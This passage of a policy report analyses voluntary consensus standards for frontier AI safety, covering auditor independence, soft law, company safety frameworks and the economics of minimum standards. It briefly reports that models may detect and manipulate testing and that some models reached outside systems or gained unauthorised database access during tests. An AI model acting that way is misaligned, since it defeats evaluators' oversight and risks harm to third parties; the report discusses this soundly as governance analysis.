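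For now, each signatory can choose its own test of independence. A legal duty alone would not solve this. Illinois passed a law requiring audits of AI developers, but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) objects that the law relies on "a profession that does not exist". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

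The accord lacks much of the institutional structure that financial auditing has. *Financial Assurance*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes a system in which one independent non-profit writes the accounting standards and another oversees the auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises both and approves the second body's rules and budget.

AI auditors would have existing work to build on, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on selling other services to audit clients. It also cites AEF-1, a first set of standards for frontier AI evaluators, which requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. A consensus standard could adopt these rules, so Desai's criticism is partly an argument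 for writing one.

In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Nguyen reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish findings without editorial control. He adds that AI companies have often paid the same evaluators for other testing work and hired away their staff. He wants the companies to disclose these payments and to fund evaluators through an independent non-profit.

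Even an independent auditor with full access can certify only what the model did when tested. Nguyen et al. had argued in July that a certificate issued at one moment is a poor guide to a system that keeps changing. Customers could reasonably rely on such a certificate if it stated its expiry date, which version the auditor tested and what the audit left out.

### A voluntary text in place of a law

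A legislator facing demands for an AI law could point to an agreed standard and say that the work is under way. Companies that had paid to comply with the standard could argue that a statute would only duplicate it. A weak standard might therefore do harm even if every company followed it faithfully.

Soft law means guidelines, codes and private standards that no court directly enforces. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu (2026) accepts that soft law is quick to produce and involves many parties. But Liu writes that it "was never meant to be a permanent solution", and that treating it as one could bring "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

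Liu's main example is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. It invites companies to submit unreleased models for federal assessment up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners, and it forbids compulsory licensing. Liu asks whether the administration intends the order to lead to a statute or to remain in place without one. However, the order is weak evidence that voluntary rules displace law, because the administration chose the voluntary scheme and ruled out licensing at the same time, and it might well have opposed licensing even with no scheme to offer instead.

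*AI governance on the ground vs on the books* (2022) praises flexible company practices that can complement formal law or sometimes be "a substitute for" it. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* supports company safety policies but rejects them as a substitute for law, because voluntary commitments are unlikely to reach every developer.

The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) observes that soft law and hard law coexist in many industries. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would make it a step towards regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for tougher laws since California passed SB 53, but SB 53 is a statute, so their requests are weak evidence of what would follow a purely voluntary standard.

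### Facts the case depends on

Most of this case is plausible mechanisms and comparisons with other industries, but it depends on claims that people can check. The critics expect drafters to start from company frameworks and keep the gaps in them. A first draft that required a stated limit on total risk, or at least a published estimate of it, would be evidence against this prediction. The critics also expect reluctant developers to keep requirements weak despite the balance rules. Outsiders could test this by comparing successive drafts with the written objections to them.

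The false-assurance argument depends on whether buyers, insurers and officials stop asking questions once they see a certificate. If they do, even an accurate certificate could leave the public less protected. A narrow certificate does limited damage as long as they read the scope of the audit and keep asking questions.

To show that a weak standard would displace a stronger law, critics need evidence that legislators would otherwise have passed one soon enough to matter. Where no such law was likely, a weak standard would take away little legal protection, though it could still mislead the people who rely on it.

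## The case for standardising only what is settled

A group more cautious than either the supporters or the critics of an early standard thinks its effect on practice depends on what the drafters codify and when. The other two camps often argue as if a standard would treat every subject alike. Some parts of frontier safety, such as how outsiders report a software flaw, are familiar enough to write down in detail, but others, such as how to find out what a new model can do, change with almost every model. The cautious group would write detailed rules only where practice has settled, and would ask for broad duties or better evidence elsewhere.

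### What formal standards bodies can keep up with

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) reports interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. Some wrote standards for the formal bodies, some worked for rival organisations, and others used standards in companies or governments. The study focused on fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model used to sort job applications might be unfair, for example, if it preferred applicants with typically male names.

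The interviewees respected the international bodies for their procedures and broad membership, but said that few companies adopt their AI standards. A railway benefits from using the standard track gauge because its trains can then run on other companies' lines, but a fairness standard mainly protects other people, so a company gains little from it unless the law or its customers reward compliance. Companies also faced a confusing choice between formal standards and similar documents from industry groups and government institutes. Certificates might encourage adoption, but models change so often that it might be better to certify the organisation rather than the model.

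Another difficulty was that standards committees settle disputes on technical grounds, while fairness is partly a question of values. Under an American rule of thumb, hiring may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

Participation also required a lot of time. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society members struggle to find five. Each country has one vote, so a multinational can gain influence by placing experts on several national committees.

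However, interviewees said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Their absence complicates the critics' prediction that frontier developers will dominate the drafting. The developers may be paying more attention now, since the Frontier Model Forum supports the US project.

The last problem was speed. Existing methods for reducing bias mostly suit systems that sort people or things into categories, and don't transfer easily to models that write free text. Committees take 18 months or more to produce a standard, and efforts to include more people slowed them further because newcomers reopened nearly settled questions.

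Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the formal standards bodies with newer organisations, as happened with internet standards. But internet companies needed common standards for their machines to connect, whereas AI companies have less reason to cooperate on safety without outside pressure. Speeding up the formal bodies' procedures would weaken the consensus that gives their standards authority, and the process would still be slow compared with AI development.

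They therefore recommend that formal bodies handle "trailing-edge" matters, which are well-established problems that a process or management standard can cover. Quicker partners, such as government AI safety institutes and the engineering consortium MLCommons, would handle "leading-edge" matters, such as how to test the newest models. A formal standard could then require an evaluation while a partner published the test and kept it up to date.

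### How far a fairness study applies to catastrophic risk

The study does not claim that fairness represents every problem in AI governance. But slow committees, expensive participation and weak incentives are mostly not specific to fairness, and would probably hamper a standard on weapons or hacking too. Conflicting values are a smaller problem for such a standard. Countries disagree about fair hiring, but hardly any would defend a model that helped someone build a biological weapon. They could still disagree about how much risk to accept and how much to spend on reducing it.

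The evidence is also much thinner for catastrophic risk. A company can check thousands of hiring decisions for bias, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted epidemics to check a safeguard against. It is riskier for a public committee to debate a detailed test of weapons knowledge than a measure of fairness, because the details might help someone who wants to do harm. Both differences strengthen the case for waiting.

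On the other hand, waiting could do far more harm. An employer that discovers bias can correct the system and reconsider the applicants it rejected, but nobody can undo an epidemic. The interviews are good evidence of what standards committees can manage, but much weaker evidence of how long society can safely wait.

### Broad principles first, specific rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide how detailed each requirement should be. It compares a specific rule, such as a speed limit, with a principle, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". A driver knows in advance what the speed limit allows, and a camera can enforce it. The principle also accounts for fog and ice, but someone has to judge each case.

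On this view, policymakers should allow a specific rule only if experts understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. They should also ask how much companies need legal certainty and how far companies' interests match the public's. Who should write the details depends on who has the knowledge, who can update the text quickly, and whether a higher authority can supervise the writers.

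Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices the British government listed in 2023. They concluded that rules on reporting information about models could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to hold it back. They thought rules on reporting ordinary software flaws could be specific too, since companies have run reporting schemes for years. They placed security for model weights in the middle.

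They wanted requirements for capability thresholds and evaluations to stay broad, even in voluntary standards, which are normally more detailed than the laws they support. Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities with better prompts, tools or further training. The best way to do this differs between models, and a developer's staff usually know its models best.

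Requirements should become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise. The paper would favour a rule-heavy approach if policymakers could write down adequate safety measures, if people outside the developers could innovate on safety about as well as the developers can, and if legal certainty were a main goal. These conditions have no dates or measurements, so a reluctant committee could always say that practice was still immature. A standard could guard against this by setting a date by which the committee must either replace each broad principle with a rule or explain publicly why it cannot.

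American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles. The shift began in the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents such as Three Mile Island. But Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, whereas AI regulators know less.

The proposal therefore depends on close supervision. A regulator might require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It might even keep staff permanently in developers' offices, and it would need the power to correct poor practice. The assumption is that regulators can judge a company's safety measures more easily than they can design such measures themselves.

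A voluntary consensus standard has no such regulator. If its drafters adopted the broad principles without the supervision, they would take only the part that companies find easy. The White House accord comes close to this, because each company chooses the controls its auditor will check.

### Making evidence the first duty

In their Carnegie report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and acting too late an "evidence dilemma". Their answer, which they call "trust but verify", combines disclosure by companies with checks by public bodies. Companies would still design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and New York and Illinois have since produced similar frameworks.

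Drafters can require companies to report serious incidents without knowing which safeguards will work best next year. The reports will still be useful if the drafters turn out to be wrong about safeguards. But disclosure solves only part of the dilemma, because a company can describe a weak safeguard honestly without improving it. Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be treated as final.

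They also report that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The argument for collecting evidence before setting firmer requirements is therefore weaker for hacking than for biological weapons, where there is much less experience to learn from.

Disclosure also has to be informative. According to Mondaq's *California AI policy report outlines proposed comprehensive regulatory framework*, the 2025 California report found much company transparency performative and limited by "systemic opacity in key areas". If a standard only told companies to be transparent, it might produce more performative disclosure. The standard could instead list what they must report and in what form. Schuett and colleagues think this is one of the areas where specific rules are already possible.

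These researchers' agreement is useful, but they did not reach it entirely independently. Ziosi co-wrote both the interview study and the Carnegie report. Two other contributors to the Carnegie report work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Schuett was based when he wrote on principles and rules.

### The fear of entrenched incumbents

Aidan Gomez of Cohere also wants standards to rest on evidence, but he worries mainly about the companies they might shut out. *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, his "cartel" essay of September 2026, relies on two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to join them. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption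 from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

These precedents apply better to an industry-run body with power over model releases than to an INCITS committee, which any interested party may join. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. But Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, likewise said that the AI giants want "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

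The Cato Institute generally prefers limited regulation. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) would confine new governance to clear market failures affecting AI adoption and research, or to cases where regulatory uncertainty holds back important development. Economists usually count harm to outsiders as a market failure, but Frazier's wording concerns adoption and research more than public danger. Londono welcomed the voluntary White House accord but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

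Gomez and the safety critics agree that the largest developers should not write everyone's rules, and that rules need better evidence. But the safety critics fear that a standard will demand too little of very dangerous systems. *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that Gomez has challenged predictions of doom. He and Cato worry more about rules that are too restrictive or that favour established companies.

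Both complaints could be true of the same standard. Suppose its committees, records and audits cost a company $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and 5% for one with $100 million. The smaller company bears a much heavier burden for its size, and if the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, the public gains little protection.

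Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour could make this worse. They count the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, among the quicker bodies already producing documents that work like standards. If the Forum wrote the leading-edge tests, the most important details would not be subject to the rules on balance and appeal that govern formal committees. Government institutes would be safer partners in this respect, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with the formal bodies appeared weak.

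### Procedures that change nothing

The main objection to standardising only what is settled is that most settled practices are procedures, which a company can follow without making its models any safer. Cautious drafters might therefore produce a standard as weak as the one the safety critics expect from bargaining among developers.

Defenders of the cautious approach reply that companies can evade detailed rules too. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars used software to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A company held to a broad principle cannot defend itself just by showing that it passed a test. But this reply works only if someone has the authority to reject the company's interpretation of the principle, because otherwise the principle is even easier to satisfy than the test.

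Suppose a committee wants developers to check new models for hacking ability. It could write a principle: "Before release, use adequate methods to find out whether the model could give serious help with cyberattacks." It could write a process rule: "Before release, test the model for hacking ability, have an independent party test it too, record the results and consider them in the release decision." Or it could specify the exact test: "Give the model these 50 hacking tasks, with these tools and two hours for each. If it solves more than ten, apply the stricter safeguards."

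In the first year, all three might lead a company to run the same test. A year later, the company has a model that can work on one problem for days. It solves eight of the 50 tasks with the original tools and the two-hour limit, and 35 with better tools and two days per task.

The fixed test misses the change. The score of 8 is below the limit, so an auditor has to pass the model. The process rule lets the company and the independent tester reuse last year's methods, and if they do, they also miss the change. If the tester tries longer runs, the score of 35 goes into the record, but the company can consider it and still release the model without further safeguards.

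The principle covers the longer runs, because a two-hour limit is no longer adequate for a model that can work for days. But the company may insist that two hours is still enough. If nobody can overrule it, the principle won't in practice cover whatever the company prefers not to look for.

The fixed test could still be useful if the committee applied it in one direction only. A score above ten would always trigger the stricter safeguards. A lower score would prove nothing, so the company would still have to meet the broad principle. A quicker partner could replace the tasks every few months. If the partner fell behind, the old test would do less harm, as long as someone outside the company could still demand the two-day runs.

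## What a consensus text drafted from today's frameworks would require

Supporters and critics of an early standard both expect a committee to start from the developers' own frameworks. The standard's strictness would depend on what developers commit to in those frameworks and which of those commitments the committee includes.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI's assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, marks twelve companies on each of 65 criteria. A mark of 0% means that the framework never mentions the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, and 50% that it covers the subject with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" earns a higher mark than loose wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the first marks and two others checked them for consistency. They read only the frameworks, so a company that tests its models carefully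 without promising to do so gets no credit for that testing.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less. Nine scored zero on searching for kinds of danger that nobody has yet listed. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, mostly because companies described research they hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

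SaferAI also calculated that a company adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, which covers who decides, who advises and who checks, but only 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting limits and thresholds. SaferAI suggests that developers could copy good governance from banks and nuclear operators but haven't, whereas good methods of analysing frontier risks may not exist yet.

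### How far the choice of criteria matters

SaferAI took its criteria, which it calls aspirational, from its own earlier proposal, which adapts practices from aviation and nuclear power. A low mark therefore measures how far a framework falls short of practices in those industries. It does not show that the company is careless or that it could have written a better framework.

The ranking depends on the weights. The four parts of the assessment count equally, and Anthropic leads because it scored 49% for governance. Without governance, OpenAI leads with 33%, Anthropic drops to 29%, and G42, an Emirati company, falls from third place to fifth. (SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.) The frameworks would score poorly under any weights, because no company reached 50% in any part.

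Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, looks beyond the frameworks to companies' wider safety work. It gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to Google DeepMind's 20%, because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. SaferAI's approach is more useful for predicting what a committee could copy, since a committee drafts from written text.

The marks could also be too generous. SaferAI checks whether a commitment exists, so a company can score well for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. The marks also don't show whether companies keep their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

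### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records only whether each of twelve frameworks contains each of nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Capability thresholds, the timing of tests, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development each appear in eight or nine frameworks. Seven, the fewest for any element, include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

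Each element therefore appears in more than half of the frameworks, and six companies have all nine elements, which looks like the growing consensus that the Frontier Model Forum described. But SaferAI's marks show that frameworks can share an element and still treat it very differently. METR counts OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the nine companies that address the timing of tests, while SaferAI gives all three 0% for testing frequency because it was looking for regular intervals. Anthropic got 100% for setting intervals in both time and computing power.

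Thresholds also vary. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's framework measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world that has no generative AI. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a rival's dangerous product might not meet the threshold. A committee that wrote "set a threshold for biological weapons" could satisfy all three companies without settling which comparison to use.

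The frameworks differ even in the dangers they cover. In METR's table, eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons. The exception is Cohere's, which covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

### Three possible drafts

SaferAI's published marks let us estimate how much would depend on the committee's rule for choosing clauses. If the committee kept only what every company already does, this *shared draft* would score about 2%, based on the lowest mark on each criterion and SaferAI's weights. At least one company scores zero on 55 of the 65 criteria, and the lowest mark on each of the other ten is 10%.

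A committee that followed ordinary practice would produce a *typical draft*, which would get the middle mark on each criterion and score about 14% overall. That is less than the median company's 18%, because companies do well on different criteria and the typical draft loses most of those strengths. A *composite draft*, made from the best commitment on each criterion, would score 54%, according to SaferAI.

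| | Shared draft | Typical draft | Composite draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SaferAI's criteria | About 2% | About 14% | 54% |
| Capability thresholds | None | Described in words | Several levels, a few with numbers |
| Timing of tests | No rule | Stated loosely | Fixed intervals of time and computing power |
| Halting work | No rule | Promised, with room for discretion | A firm halt at the highest threshold |
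| Outside audit of the framework | None | A possibility | Every year |
| Board committee able to reverse decisions | None | None | Yes |

The consensus text might require companies to apply safeguards to the models they release, have some way of overseeing their safety policy, and update it from time to time. Every company would already meet these requirements when the text took effect.

The typical draft would do more. If it included all nine of METR's elements, six companies would have to add to their frameworks. Cohere would need five new elements, Naver and Nvidia four each, xAI three, Magic two and Amazon one. But of the five companies that SaferAI treats as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), only xAI would have to add any. The draft would improve the least complete frameworks, as supporters expect, but require almost nothing new from the developers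 whose models are probably the most dangerous.

A consensus text would also leave a good deal out. On 23 of the 65 criteria, at least seven companies score zero, so the committee would have no ordinary practice to copy. These criteria include having an executive in charge of risk, an internal audit of AI safety, and a board committee that oversees decisions about risk.

No company could meet the composite draft without changing its framework. The draft would include G42's yearly outside audits, Nvidia's emergency drills, Anthropic's anonymous reporting for staff with concerns, and OpenAI's board committee with the power to reverse management's decisions. But no framework has a numerical limit on total risk that the draft could borrow, or a measurable target for safeguards, such as the largest share of attacks that may succeed.

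Some clauses in the consensus text would also come from companies with less at stake. Companies outside the leading five scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria, and SaferAI notes that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. A yearly audit, for example, might be easy for a developer whose models trail the frontier but disruptive for one that releases a new frontier model every few months.

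Consensus under ANSI's rules does not require unanimity, so a committee would not have to settle for the shared draft. It could start with the typical draft and borrow stronger clauses one at a time. Opponents would struggle to call a clause impractical when another developer had already published it. They could still object that it didn't suit their own business, and several large developers who kept objecting could probably block it.

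### What existing risk standards would add

The committee could also borrow from older standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000, which is for organisations of every kind, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. It also draws on a guide to safety clauses and a standard for medical devices.

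The frameworks are more specific about frontier AI than general risk standards are, with named dangers and thresholds tied to safeguards. Some use a quick test to decide whether a slower one is necessary. Microsoft, for example, first looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs a deeper assessment if it finds them. General risk standards rarely include such triggers, and they cover stress tests by outsiders less than the frameworks do.

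But the frameworks often leave basic matters unstated, including the meaning of "risk". ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the medical-device standard defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. If a developer's objectives include selling its model, its managers may count a delayed launch as a risk under the ISO 31000 definition and weigh it along with the others, whereas the medical-device definition covers only harm.

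Most frameworks also give no reasons for setting a threshold at one level rather than another. Anthropic, which was among the most explicit, explained that its safety levels loosely followed the American government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Companies also do not explain how they turn test results into estimates of risk. If a company decided that a model crossed its threshold by answering 80% of a set of expert biology questions correctly, an outsider would still not know how much more likely an attack had become, or how many people it might hurt.

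The medical-device standard lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically checking whether the differences could create new hazards. This rule would suit AI developers well, as they also rely on earlier results. Anthropic, for instance, used a fuller assessment only for models notably more capable than ones it had already tested. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether developers examine the differences as carefully as a device maker must.

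They recommend combining the rigour of the older standards with the detail of the frameworks. A combined text would oblige companies to define risk, justify their thresholds and record how they reached each decision. That would make weak choices easier to criticise, though a company could justify a lenient threshold at length and keep it. (Siméon Campos co-wrote both this comparison and SaferAI's assessment, so it is less surprising that both find thresholds poorly tied to risk.)

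### How the frameworks have changed

A committee would be drafting from documents that developers keep revising. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the original policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) no longer promised to pause regardless of what rivals did.

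The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does this for the same reason that supporters give for a standard, which is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

Anthropic's plans for itself and the recommendations for the industry can differ considerably. One threshold is AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. At that point Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its own AI development and publish reports on risk. The industry recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that its models won't make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely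 to cause a catastrophe. A committee would get a demanding performance requirement if it copied the recommendation, but only a list of projects if it copied the company's plan.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own, but it wants outside bodies to judge every developer's safety arguments. It suggests that standards organisations and auditors could begin doing so through voluntary arrangements. This position weakens the assumption that a standard drafted from developers' practice can require no more than they already promise. However, it is unclear whether Anthropic's representatives would vote in a committee for a clause requiring outside review, and its rivals might not.

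Anthropic gave up a firm promise about stopping, but it accepted more scrutiny of its decisions to continue. Version 3.0 of the policy introduced regular risk reports. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board of directors, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision was also mixed. It added the clause on rivals, which *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked to competitive pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for sufficiently reducing risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent review, found the new text clearer and much better on models that might act against OpenAI's wishes inside the company. But the reviewer thought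 it was a weak commitment because it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

OpenAI also narrowed the range of dangers it tracked, dropping persuasion, which thezvi criticised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The first version of the framework had set up a team effort to find new categories of risk, but SaferAI gives the second version 0% for this. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for legal compliance in May 2026, it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

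SaferAI found that two other revisions made commitments vaguer. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had a threshold for AI that sped up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0, from September 2025, refers to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". It also no longer names the internal councils that review decisions, and it allows the company to consider rivals' models when judging the added risk of its own. In February 2025, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. The August text also left out specific capability thresholds that an earlier draft had contained. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

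Neither company published a clear justification for its changes, whereas Anthropic explained its own at length. SaferAI accepts that a company might weaken its public wording while improving its practice. But a drafting committee would have only the wording to work from, so its text would depend on when it was drafted. In January 2026 the committee could have copied Anthropic's promise to pause. Anthropic had dropped that promise almost four months before ANSI invited people to join the American project in June.

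### Whether the methods are ready

Some gaps in the frameworks exist because companies have not adopted methods that others use, and some exist because nobody has a reliable method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* helps separate the two because it sorts unsolved problems by cause: experts disagree about the science, frontier AI does not fit established risk management methods, or organisations fail to apply what is already agreed.

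The paper lists ten problems in planning, where a company decides what to cover and how much risk to accept. It attributes five to poor implementation, five to a poor fit with established methods, and none to a lack of scientific agreement. Of the eleven problems in risk analysis, where companies test models and estimate harm, it attributes five to a lack of scientific agreement, four to a poor fit with established methods, and two to poor implementation. These counts are only a rough guide, because the list is not exhaustive and a subject may have few known problems because researchers have hardly explored it.

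A committee could set some firm rules without waiting for new science, such as requiring developers to list a model's foreseeable misuses or barring them from vetoing an outside assessor's report. It would have much more trouble specifying a test that shows a model to be safe, because results can change with small differences in how testers word a question, as well as with the tools and time they allow the model.

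Tests of safeguards have similar weaknesses. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on released models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Results also depend on the attackers' skill, so a safeguard that lasts forty hours against one team might last four against another. A requirement to withstand forty hours of expert attack would need a way to ensure that the teams are comparably skilled.

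A model may also recognise that it is being tested and could behave well only until the test ends, so a good result would be weak evidence of how it behaves afterwards. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on AI systems that might sabotage their users, but declines to guarantee it, partly because models "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, which would make that evidence suspect too.

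In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. A test of a dangerous ability should not itself put strangers' computers at risk, yet such a test would comply with a clause that required only "test each model for hacking ability and record the result." None of METR's nine common elements deals with keeping a model inside its test, so a committee that used them as a checklist could easily miss the subject. The incidents show that several leading developers had not reliably solved this problem, but they are poor evidence of how often tests go wrong, because nobody has published a count of the tests that stayed contained.

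An inconclusive test can still be useful if the framework specifies how to respond to it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models at that level even during development. Anthropic had acted on a similar doubt in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections.

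A standard could require any developer that cannot show a model is below a threshold to apply the safeguards for a model above it. This rule would not need a perfect test, and two leading developers have already treated doubt as a reason for caution. It would work only if the developer had set the threshold low enough and tested thoroughly enough for the relevant ability. The European Code of Practice calls for a safety margin to cover such errors, but *Open Problems* finds that developers often fail to include one.

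## How a minimum requirement changes what the best and worst firms do

A standard based on the typical draft would require almost nothing new of the leading developers, but it could still change their behaviour. It would make their weaker rivals safer, and it could change what a company gains by staying ahead. Economists have studied both effects for decades in models of minimum quality standards, which ban the sale of anything below a set quality. Most of this work concerns ordinary products such as refrigerators and televisions, whose buyers will pay for quality.

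### How a better rival can push the leader up

A minimum standard can lead a firm that already exceeds it to raise its quality further. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) shows this in a model where two firms choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. If their products were similar, the firms could compete only by cutting prices, so one aims for high quality and the other for low. A minimum forces the low-quality firm to improve, which makes the products more similar and increases price competition. The high-quality firm then raises its own quality to restore some of the difference.

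A worked example shows how strong this pull is. Buyers' taste for quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a product of quality *s* is worth *s* times that taste to each buyer. Developing quality *s* costs a firm *s*²/2, however many units it sells. If the high firm offers quality *H* and the low firm offers *L*, price competition gives the high firm revenue of

*4H²(H − L) / (4H − L)²*

and the low firm revenue of

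*HL(H − L) / (4H − L)²*.

Each firm picks the quality that leaves it the most revenue after costs, given what the other firm offers.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Low firm's quality | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| High firm's quality | 0.253 | 0.260 |
| High firm's price | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Share of people who buy | 79% | 81% |
| High firm's profit | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The minimum requirement also raises the high firm's quality, but only slightly. The low firm's quality rises by two thirds and the high firm's by 2.5%. In absolute terms, the high firm's increase is about a fifth of the low firm's. Buyers gain because both products improve and the better one gets cheaper. The high firm loses over a fifth of its profit, so it has a reason to oppose the rule even though it already complies.

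A stricter minimum would not help much. With a minimum of about 0.096, twice the quality the low firm would choose for itself, the leader's quality reaches only 0.264. Above that, the low firm would lose money and leave the market. The leader would then have no rival to stay ahead of and would choose 0.25, slightly less than it offered with no rule.

### Where the pull weakens or reverses

In Ronnen's model, firms compete on price. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) has them compete on quantity instead, so each firm decides how much to sell and the market then sets the price. In this model, a mild minimum always lowers total welfare, the combined gains of buyers and firms.

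If the firms in the worked example competed on quantity instead of price, with the same buyers and costs, they would choose qualities of 0.090 and 0.252. A minimum of 0.10 would then raise the leader's quality by only 0.0004 and lower total welfare by about half a percent. Under price competition, the minimum of 0.08 raised total welfare by about 5%. Firms that have already set their quantities have less reason to undercut each other, so buyers gain less when the products become more alike, while the lower-quality firm still pays for the extra quality.

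AI developers don't fully fit either model, because they set prices but can sell only as much as their secured computing power allows. Valletti's result also matters less for catastrophic risk than it first appears, since a half-percent loss to buyers and firms could be well worth accepting if the rule prevented serious harm to other people. The more important difference for a safety standard is that the leading firm barely changes what it does.

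The effect of a minimum also depends on the number of firms. Pezzino modelled three identical firms competing on quantity and found that a minimum raised average quality but lowered welfare when all three firms were domestic. Earlier work on more than two firms competing on price had not found that rise in average quality. Frontier AI has more than two serious competitors, so the two-firm result is an unreliable guide to it.

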